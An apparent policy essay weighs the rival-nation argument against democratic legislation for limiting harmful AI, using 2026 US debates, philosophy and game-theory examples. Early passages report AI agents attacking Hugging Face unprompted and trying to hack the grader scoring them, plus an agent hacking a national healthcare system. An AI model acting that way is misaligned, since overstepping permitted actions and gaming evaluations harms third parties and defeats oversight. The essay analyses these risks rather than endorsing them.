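# Rivals or lawmakers: does the argument that "the enemy will do it anyway" or democratic legislation do more to stop harmful AI?

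## What are the two positions, and which harms is each meant to stop?

Governments can try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting what companies may build, sell or do with it. Two claims dominate the debate over whether they should. The first, the rival argument, is that a country achieves nothing by limiting a dangerous technology alone, because its rivals will develop it anyway and gain an advantage. In the AI debate, the country is usually the United States and the rival China. The second is that elected legislatures are the rightful bodies to set limits on dangerous AI and should do so. Democratic legislation here means binding rules passed by an elected legislature, which excludes company pledges, presidential orders and voluntary accords.

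Both claims were being made by February 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, when German Bender, an analyst at the Swedish think tank Arena, wrote *The global AI race* for Social Europe. He contrasted technology companies' race for profit with the European Union's slower political work on its AI Act. He asked for more regulation but doubted that authoritarian states would comply with European rules, and noted that China's home market was large enough for AI to develop there under quite different ones. By the autumn of 2026 the same doubt was central to American politics, and some of the people asking for restraint were building the technology.

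### The exchange of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, published an essay asking his own industry to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the targets they chose, and they tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that a more capable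 swarm with the same inclinations might, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is one executive's judgement, but it explains why he changed his mind.

Dario Amodei wants to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. His remedy is pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without halting development. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous system would behave. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. With current models, he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts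 with outside evaluators working inside each company and ends with coordination between governments. It relies on voluntary action in the meantime because he expects laws to take time, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, replied only "Dario is right," according to NDTV's *Pause AI* (2026).

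Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, answered the next day on CNN. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He was fine with frontier companies choosing to slow down, but he objected to Congress imposing it. President Donald Trump told reporters the same day that the United States led China and should keep its lead, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Womack, 2026, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*). On October 8, Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, made the same argument at a technology conference. "China's not going to stop," he said, according to MeriTalk, adding that a global pause would be hard to enforce.

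These men objected to limits that would slow AI development, but none of them argued for doing nothing. Guthrie opposed both a moratorium and congressional inaction. Johnson told reporters on September 15 that AI companies "can self-regulate", but Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers.

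Other members of Congress wanted binding limits quickly. A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act," they wrote, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The most sweeping proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas. On September 23 they introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people across most domains or could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled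 Congress. Sanders found the executives' proposal too weak, saying that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" in a press release reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Common Dreams reported Casar's complaint that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck."

Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a hostile official response. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition" and called for all parties to develop AI together, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. Neither response makes clear whether China would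 match an American slowdown.

### Two claims of different kinds

The strongest form of the rival argument does not depend on AI being safe. Suppose two countries can both build a dangerous system, and one forbids its companies to do so. The other country still builds it, perhaps a little later. People in the country that held back face much the same danger, and they have given up the defences, bargaining power and influence over international rules that a lead would have brought them. A lead is the number of months by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's. If the rival is a dictatorship, the outcome is worse than if the first country had gone ahead. On this argument, unilateral restraint, a limit that one country places on itself without a matching commitment from its rivals, therefore weakens that country's security without reducing the danger from AI.

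People who are badly frightened of AI can hold this view. Amodei is one of them, at least in part. He told CBS News that the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China would not honour a slowdown. His company, Anthropic, goes further, arguing in a paper on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 that democracies have to lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

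The case for legislation is that the people who bear the risk of AI did not choose to run it and cannot remove the executives who did, but they can vote out their representatives. Companies under commercial pressure also tend to move faster than any of them would like, which Amodei himself calls a "race to the bottom", and a company can drop a pledge when keeping it becomes expensive. A statute binds every developer in the country, including the reckless ones, and courts can enforce it. On this view, a legislature should set the limits on dangerous AI in public, after hearing from everyone they affect. Sanders told the Senate on December 2, "Our job is to represent ordinary Americans, not big tech oligarchs," according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Amodei prefers to begin with voluntary steps but concedes that "society must have a say in how this technology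 is used."

The two positions address different questions. The rival argument is about consequences, and whether it is true depends on facts such as how China behaves, how long the American lead is and how much a lead matters. The case for legislation is mainly about who should have the authority to decide, and by what procedure. A person can accept both. For example, a House majority that votes down a moratorium for fear of China is acting on the rival argument while using the authority that the case for legislation assigns to it.

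In 2026, people held nearly every combination of the two positions. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, shared the platform with Guthrie on October 8 and agreed with him that slowing AI development was not an option. Lieu accepts the argument about rivals as a reason not to slow down, but he still wants Congress to legislate. He and a Republican colleague have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. He presents it as a safety measure that would not prevent anyone from building a model.

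Governors and presidents can impose safeguards without waiting for rivals or legislatures to act. On September 23, Oregon governor Tina Kotek ordered her state to develop safeguards for the AI systems it buys, including independent safety reviews. The measure is modest, and MeriTalk's account does not report her discussing China. President Trump has combined the rival argument with a softer executive action. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

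Sanders and Casar also take rivals seriously. Their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders also asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, China's leader, to pause advanced AI. The sponsors of the strictest proposal in Congress evidently think an American ban is not enough on its own.

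Either position could be right without refuting the other. Even if Congress is entitled to decide, its members would still have to work out how to vote, and proving that China will keep developing AI would not settle who should weigh that fact against the dangers at home. Both positions bear on the narrower question of whether a particular limit reduces a particular harm when rivals do not adopt it, and the answer varies a good deal with the harm.

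### Three groups of harm

*Harms at home* come from AI that people, companies or officials use on others in the same country. Examples include intimate deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people, and a government's surveillance of its own citizens. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman fears both losing control and AI concentrating excessive power in one person or company. The second fear belongs here when that person or company is domestic.

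What a rival does hardly changes the value of a limit on these harms. A law that punishes the makers of deepfakes and a rule against warrantless face recognition protect Americans whatever China permits at home. Politicians who use the rival argument seem to accept this in practice. In March 2026 Johnson urged government to resist "the siren song of control", and in the same speech he called for a national framework to protect children. Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race* adds that Trump had just released a plan with guardrails against self-harm and sexual exploitation on AI platforms that children use. Johnson's complaint about this kind of regulation was that he thought a patchwork of state rules would confuse the market, which is an objection to the burden of the rules and does not dispute their benefit.

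However, someone in the country may commit the harm with a tool from abroad, which makes the law harder to enforce. Sanders also lists job losses among the domestic threats, but foreign rivals' conduct matters for a limit on automation, because a firm that keeps workers instead of using AI may lose business to a foreign competitor that automates.

*Harms that spread* start in a country's own frontier systems and reach beyond them. Loss of control is the gravest. Cyberattacks are the most familiar, whether an agent launches them unasked or a criminal directs them. Bioterrorism carried out with the help of a domestic model also belongs in this group. The Hugging Face incident was a small example of such harms. Sanders cited another in his December speech, saying that Australia's prime minister had disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent hacked into the country's healthcare system.

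For these harms a rival's conduct reduces the value of a domestic limit without necessarily destroying it. A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how. Let p be the chance that a country's own systems cause a disaster that crosses borders, and q the chance that the rival's systems do, and treat the two as independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq.

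If p is the chance of disaster from domestic AI and q the chance from a rival's, a limit that removes the domestic source lowers the total chance by p(1 − q). With p and q both at 10%, the total falls from 19% to 10%, a drop nearly as large as the domestic risk. With p still at 10% and q at 90%, it falls only from 91% to 90%. So even if the rival will build the system anyway, the limit is nearly useless only if the rival's system is almost certain to cause the disaster. This calculation assumes that the limit doesn't change how many risks the rival takes. The limit would be worth less if it provoked recklessness abroad, and more if it calmed a race.

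Trump and Johnson both say that the United States is ahead. If they are right, the first systems able to escape their operators are likely to be American, and American law can reach most of the near-term dangers. The incidents that Amodei and Sanders describe involve American companies, which is consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because a comparable failure inside a Chinese company might never have become public.

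*Harms from a rival's AI* are those that another state inflicts with its own systems: defeat in war, coercion under threat, or lasting political domination. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical essay, lists examples from Amodei's writing, including swarms of armed autonomous drones and a global dictatorship that can see everything anyone does. These harms depend almost entirely on what the rival does. A limit on American developers does not directly weaken a Chinese weapon, and it makes these harms more likely if it shortens the American lead and China does not slow down. The rival argument is therefore strongest for this group of harms. Legislation can still help, but the useful laws restrict the rival's access to technology, as a ban on chip exports does, and leave domestic developers free.

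The weak point in the rivalry argument is the step from a lead in AI to domination. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military superiority when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also count. He finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." His questions are fair, but they do not show that the danger is small.

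A single rule can reduce one of these groups of harms while increasing another. A pause on training frontier models would lower the risk that an American system escapes control, but it might also give China time to catch up. Much of the quarrel between Sanders and Johnson comes from this, since Sanders talks mostly about machines that humans cannot control and Johnson about national security. Amodei fears both outcomes, and Kumari notes that he admits the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh armies and industry. The conditions that would make a lead decisive would also make loss of control most dangerous in the country that holds the lead.

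## Does it follow that a country should not hold back because its rival will not?

Speaker Johnson gave CNN the rival argument in a single sentence. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival will develop the dangerous technology whatever we do.
2. A limit on our own developers costs us the lead.
3. The rival's lead would do us more harm than the limit would prevent.
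4. So we should not impose the limit.

The conclusion follows if a country should reject any limit that leaves it worse off overall, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to deny a premise. Premises 2 and 3 are enough by themselves to justify rejecting the limit. Premise 1 rules out the possibility that the rival would stop when we did, in which case neither country would lose ground. Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, asserted premise 3 when he ordered the military to adopt AI in a range of systems, saying that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." Alignment here means getting an AI system to act as its designers and users intend. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes the remark to attack the thinking behind it.

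Premise 3 rests on further claims that politicians seldom spell out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Proponents assume that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it alone will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate the world), that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or probably will. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that the United States could finish a race ahead of China and still be worse off than if neither had run it. Supporting premise 3 therefore requires comparing how America would fare if it raced with how it would fare if it held back, rather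 than with how China would fare.

People also use the rival argument to make three different claims:

- **Futility:** the limit makes no difference, because the harm will come from the rival anyway.
- **Defeat:** the limit makes things worse, because the rival wins.
- **Safety through a lead:** only a country that is well ahead can afford to slow down when AI becomes dangerous, so it has to get ahead first.

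Futility and defeat are old objections to reform. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman traced them through attacks on the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. Opponents of each said that the reform would change nothing, would backfire, or would endanger something valuable already won. Hirschman noticed that the first two objections are hard to reconcile, since futility assumes that policy has little effect and backfire assumes that it has a large one. The rival argument can avoid this inconsistency, because a limit might leave the danger from AI unchanged and still affect which country holds power. But a speaker who moves between claiming that a limit would be futile and claiming that it would bring defeat should say which is meant, because different facts would refute each claim.

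### When does "someone else will" make an act harmless?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the futility claim in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). His main case is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover pointed out that the same excuse would cover hired killers and police torturers, since someone is always willing to do those jobs.

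Glover nevertheless found the excuse hard to dismiss for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help. A state in a nuclear standoff that asked this, and ignored how others would react, might decide to disarm, and it could be destroyed if no other state did the same. He also rejected the principle he took from Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me, because he thought that people who follow it may keep their hands clean at someone else's expense.

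Glover thought the excuse often fails because it ignores side effects. A scientist who refuses can do something more useful instead. His refusal may also influence colleagues, who may in turn influence others, an effect Glover called a spiral. Where the side effects are too weak, he thought one should accept the excuse. That gives those who favor racing a fair reply to anyone who opposes dangerous AI on grounds of conscience alone.

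Side effects are much larger for a superpower than for an obscure chemist. Glover remarked that it might matter a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell broke ranks, and the United States is closer to Russell's position. But the spiral could run either way, since a rival that sees American restraint might relax, or might take it as an opening and speed up. Glover conceded that we often cannot tell where a spiral begins or how steep it will be.

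The weapons laboratory also differs from the AI case because it has only one vacancy. The replacement takes the job only if the scientist refuses, so the replacement's weapons are built instead of his. But if a rival country will build its own system whatever we do, as premise 1 claims, then building ours means that two dangerous systems exist instead of one. The more certain it is that the rival will build "anyway", the weaker the futility claim becomes, because the rival's danger then exists whatever we choose, and we control only the danger we add.

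For some AI harms, a rival's product replaces a domestic one. Suppose a criminal wants help writing malicious software and can get equally good help from a foreign open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run it. If a domestic limit blocks him, he will use the foreign model. Similarly, a police state that wants a surveillance system will buy it from whichever country sells one. In these cases, the claim that restraint is futile can be right. Loss of control is different because each country's system adds its own chance of escaping its operators.

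The question is harder when either country's system would be enough to cause the same disaster. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit considers a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot makes the outcome worse, yet it seems absurd that neither shooter did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each particular act. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, explains that Parfit's case rested mainly on intuitions about sets of acts that are together more than enough to cause a harm. On this view, a country can do wrong by taking part in a race that ends in catastrophe, even if holding back would not have prevented it.

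Parfit later withdrew the claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. If he was right to withdraw it, a critic can't answer the rival argument by pointing to the racers' shared guilt, and has to show what difference a country's own limit would make.

Sometimes that difference will be small, but small chances can matter. Ignoring them is another of the errors Parfit identifies (Chappell, 2021, *Parfit's Ethics*, table of contents). In the earlier calculation, where the rival's system had a 90% chance of causing disaster, a domestic limit cut the total risk by only one percentage point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic when it threatens at least 100 million lives. Cutting the chance of losing 100 million lives by one percentage point saves a million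 lives on average. The same reasoning applies to small increases in the chance that a dictatorship wins, so it does not automatically favour the limit.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that without any limit our AI carries a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's carries 5%. By the earlier formula for two independent risks, the total is

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%.

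Now suppose that a limit cuts our risk to 3%. The rival sees a chance to overtake us and takes less care, so its risk rises to 7%. The total becomes

1 − (0.97 × 0.93) = 9.8%.

The limit has made the rival more dangerous, and it still pays. To find where it stops paying, let *q* be the rival's risk after we impose the limit and set the two totals equal:

1 − 0.97(1 − *q*) = 0.145, which gives *q* ≈ 11.9%.

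The rival's risk would have to more than double before our limit made a catastrophe more likely. This result depends on our starting as the more dangerous party, which is plausible for the country with the strongest systems. It depends less than one might expect on the two risks being independent. If the two countries' systems share the same flaws, so that the less dangerous one fails only when the other does, the total risk is the larger of the two figures. The limit then lowers the total from 10% to 7%, and the rival's risk would have to exceed 10% for the limit to raise it.

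So far the example leaves out the defeat claim. Suppose the limit also raises the chance that the rival wins, in the sense of gaining lasting power over us, by 20 percentage points. Let *c* be the cost of that defeat as a fraction of the cost of a catastrophe. The limit now adds 0.2*c* to our expected losses, and the threshold falls to

*q* = (0.115 − 0.2*c*) / 0.97.

| Cost of the rival's victory, relative to a catastrophe | The limit pays until the rival's risk reaches | Does it pay if the rival's risk is 7%? |
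|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | Yes |
| 10% | 9.8% | Yes |
| 20% | 7.7% | Yes |
| 25% | 6.7% | No |
| 50% | 1.5% | No |

If living under Chinese domination would be half as bad as a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, the limit fails even if the rival becomes no more reckless, since its risk was already 5%. If domination would be more than about 58% as bad, the limit would fail even if the rival's AI were perfectly safe. A person who thinks domination would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe can therefore oppose this limit without being confused.

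The table's results also depend on the assumption that the limit raises the rival's chance of winning by 20 points. If it raised that chance by only 5 points, the limit would be worthwhile unless defeat were about 94% as bad as the catastrophe. So the dispute about premise 3 is partly about values and partly about how much a particular limit would change the odds of losing. A ban on all frontier development would affect those odds very differently from a rule requiring a month of safety tests.

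### Does a lead buy safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, made the best-known argument that a lead in AI can improve safety in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Bmann Consulting's chapter summaries, he warned that reliably controlling AI much smarter than humans is an unsolved technical problem, and that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He expected the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. He argued that a country only weeks ahead of its rival could not stop to check its work then without risking its lead. A country with a "healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it by devoting extra effort to alignment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

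In the worked example, a country that uses its lead to slow down cuts its own risk from 10% to 3% while barely changing the chance that a rival wins. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore gives no reason to reject all limits. It supports building a lead first and slowing down later, and it supports limits on anything that helps the rival catch up. It also implies that a government that never slows down gains no safety from its lead.

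Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. He seems to them to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They also warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could lead to dictatorship in the United States.

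A country might lose its lead to theft before it could use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which experts generally put AI companies at two or three, too low to stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. A rival that stole the leading model would catch up at once. Aschenbrenner anticipated this, and in one chapter he demands that the laboratories lock down their secrets, but his plan depends on their doing so first.

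A defender of the plan can say that these are reasons to prepare better, and that a country needs a lead before it can use one. They can add that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI also slows work on its safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this could be true but still think racing harms the research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers get half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that detect danger are also of little use to a developer who cannot stop when they do. A slowdown may also become more valuable as models improve, which is part of why Amodei changed his mind about one.

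### Is there anything to win?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the military AI contest with China is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities in which each advance spreads to the other side, not a race with a finish line like the contest to land on the Moon. They point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the company's first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. If the leader's advances show followers what works, then moving faster may speed up the follower as well. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want that should admit it in public.

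Supporters of racing answer, with good reason, that a temporary lead can be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post sceptical of racing, accepts that America's brief monopoly on nuclear weapons was enough to win the Second World War. AI could also differ from earlier technologies by improving itself, and a country that reached that stage a few months early might turn a small lead into an enormous one. Arbel and Tokson reply that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that electricity and hardware would slow self-improvement. Nobody has yet seen a full intelligence explosion, so neither side can be very confident, though the early signs that Amodei reported make the question more urgent.

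Even a large lead may not bring domination. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its will in any of the three. The gap between the United States and China is much smaller. This reduces the harm from defeat in the table above, but coercion over Taiwan or the loss of a war would still be bad enough to justify a hawk's concern. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits that governments apply to drugs, cars and chemicals.

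*Most Technologies Aren't Races* challenges people who worry about China but not about safety. If AI is an ordinary technology, like electricity or the car, then the country that develops it second will do fine, and nobody needs to sacrifice safety to come first. If AI can suddenly improve itself beyond human abilities, coming first matters enormously, but so does alignment, because there may be no time to correct the system. I think this is right about the two extremes, but there is also a middle case, in which AI is powerful enough to decide wars but improves slowly enough for its makers to keep control. Much of the serious case for racing depends on that middle case being likely.

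### What racing itself puts at risk

Premise 3 has to account for the disadvantages of racing as well as those of holding back. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in an American race with China to superintelligence: being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of the technology.

If the United States starts a race to stay ahead, it could end with China in front and both countries having taken less care along the way. Supporters of racing reply that a country that races may lose, but that staying out guarantees defeat. That is true if the rival will race regardless, which is premise 1. If the rival would otherwise have moved at a moderate pace, starting a race creates a risk of defeat that was not there before.

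**War.** Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and might tempt some states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. AI capabilities are also hard to count, unlike missiles, so both sides could misjudge the balance of power and enter a war expecting to win. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this last scenario. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless. But they think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly.

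The more decisive an American lead in AI would be, the stronger China's reason to act before it arrives, which weakens the hawks' argument that a clear lead would deter China and keep the peace. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that even radically advanced AI could disable China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks. If they are right, the lead would provide less military protection than its supporters hope, and China would have less reason to fear it.

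**Loss of control.** Developers can build a powerful system faster if they disregard safety, so a race rewards the one who takes the least care. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. Even careful developers may disagree about what is safe, and then the most optimistic one determines the outcome for everybody. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the worst of the three dangers because humanity as a whole could lose.

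In the example above, our own systems account for 9.5 of the 14.5 percentage points of risk, so removing their risk would remove most of the danger. The racing side replies that if China races, most of the danger exists whatever America does, so racing adds a little risk and prevents a great deal of harm. This argument works only if the rival's system is more dangerous than ours or almost certain to cause a catastrophe by itself. Some people believe a Chinese system would be much less safe than an American one. If they are right, reaching powerful AI first could be the safer course, but only for a developer that knows how to align it.

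### Can the argument make its own premise true?

An official in Beijing can make the rival argument by putting "America" where Johnson puts "China", and reach the same conclusion. Each government then races because it expects the other to, and takes the other's racing as proof that it was right. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. A month after *Situational Awareness* appeared, Deogin (2024) similarly argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that its account of national security made the dangerous world it described more likely.

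Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum centre their case on this objection, arguing that no country is bound to race and that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, and Rendall and colleagues still doubt that it has. Whether they are right about China is a separate question, which needs evidence about Chinese policy and capabilities.

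They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race no matter what. In their own illustration of the stakes, racing is still the better response to a rival that races. The conclusion they reject therefore holds if premise 1 is certain, and they argue that it is not.

A supporter of racing can accept much of this without changing their mind, because a self-fulfilling prediction still comes true. If China is already racing because of things America said in 2024, regretting them does not make America safer. China also has its own economic and military reasons to want advanced AI, and a government that relies on its rival's goodwill may learn too late that it was wrong.

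The strength of this reply depends on how confident one must be in premise 1. The worked example gives a rough estimate. Suppose the rival might respond to our limit with one of its own. If it does, its risk falls to 2%, its chance of victory does not change, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.9%. If it proceeds instead, its risk rises to 7% and its chance of victory rises by 20 points, as before. When defeat is a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, the limit is worth adopting unless we are more than 97% sure that the rival will proceed. That threshold falls to 64% when defeat is half as bad as a catastrophe, and to 38% when the two are equally bad.

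These figures rest on invented numbers, but they show that a hawk who greatly fears defeat can favour building without being certain that the rival will build too, while someone who fears catastrophe far more than defeat would need to be nearly certain. Both need to estimate the probability that China would proceed *if America held back*. Evidence that China is building quickly while America does the same does not establish that it would, and America could lose part of its lead by holding back to find out.

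## What do models of technology races say about when holding back pays?

The worked example in the last section treated the rival's response as a matter of chance, but a government chooses its response, and its choice depends on what it expects the other side to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, is the usual tool for such problems, and researchers have applied it to AI races since at least 2016. Some find that holding back becomes the better choice if the danger is large enough, while others find that it never does, however large the danger. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions that are easy to overlook.

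### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two countries each choose to pause or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. Both may pause, both may race, or one may race while the other pauses. Each country's best choice depends on how it ranks these outcomes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race while its rival pauses. Its second choice is for both to pause, its third is for both to race, and its last is to pause while its rival races. In the usual story behind the game, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. Each country likewise does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would have preferred a mutual pause. Promises don't help, because if one country trusts the other's promise and pauses, the other does best by breaking it. An agreement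 holds only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough to change this ranking.

In a stag hunt, each country likes a mutual pause best and racing alone second best. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together, though either can leave the other to catch a rabbit. Each country's best reply is to copy its rival. Both pausing and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone. If each country trusts the other to pause, neither has a reason to cheat. Without that trust, two countries that both wanted to avoid a race can still end up in one.

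Speaker Johnson's warning that China would overtake a paused America fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, since pausing alone is a country's worst outcome in either game. But the first premise of the rival argument, that the rival will race whatever we do, holds only in the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a rival that believed we would pause would want to pause too.

### A worked example

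Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 1 to a country and losing it is worth −2. A catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by *L*. The chance of one is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do, and two racing countries are equally likely to win. If both pause, each gets 0.

A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects

0.9 × 1 − 0.1*L* = 0.9 − 0.1*L*.

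A country that pauses alone expects

0.9 × (−2) − 0.1*L* = −1.8 − 0.1*L*.

If both race, each has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 2, which averages −0.5, so each expects

0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.2*L* = −0.4 − 0.2*L*.

Against a rival that pauses, racing is better if 0.9 − 0.1*L* is more than 0, which means *L* is below 9. Against a rival that races, racing is better if −0.4 − 0.2*L* is more than −1.8 − 0.1*L*, which means *L* is below 14. The table shows one value of *L* below 9, one between 9 and 14, and one above 14.

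| Cost of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Both pause | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 5 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −2.3 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| *L* = 12 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −3.0 | 0 | Copy the rival |
| *L* = 20 | −1.1 | −4.4 | −3.8 | 0 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Below 9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and from 9 to 14 it is a stag hunt. Above 14, the rival argument fails even if the rival will race anyway, because a second racer doubles the chance of catastrophe, and avoiding that added risk is worth more than an even chance of victory.

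In the middle range, pausing is the better choice only if a country is confident enough that its rival will pause too, and the confidence it needs falls as *L* rises. The country must be at least 80% sure at *L* = 10, 40% sure at 12, and 20% sure at 13.

Fear of defeat raises only the upper threshold. If the harm from losing is *K* instead of 2, that threshold becomes 4 + 5*K*, so someone who thinks defeat is at least a fifth as bad as catastrophe should race against a racing rival, however bad the catastrophe would be. The lower threshold stays at 9 whatever *K* is, because a country whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing. Fear of Chinese domination is therefore a reason to race if China is racing, but not to reject a pause that China is keeping.

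### Why a close race is the most dangerous kind

The example fixes how much risk each racer takes. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), the paper on which most later models build, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let the racers choose. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

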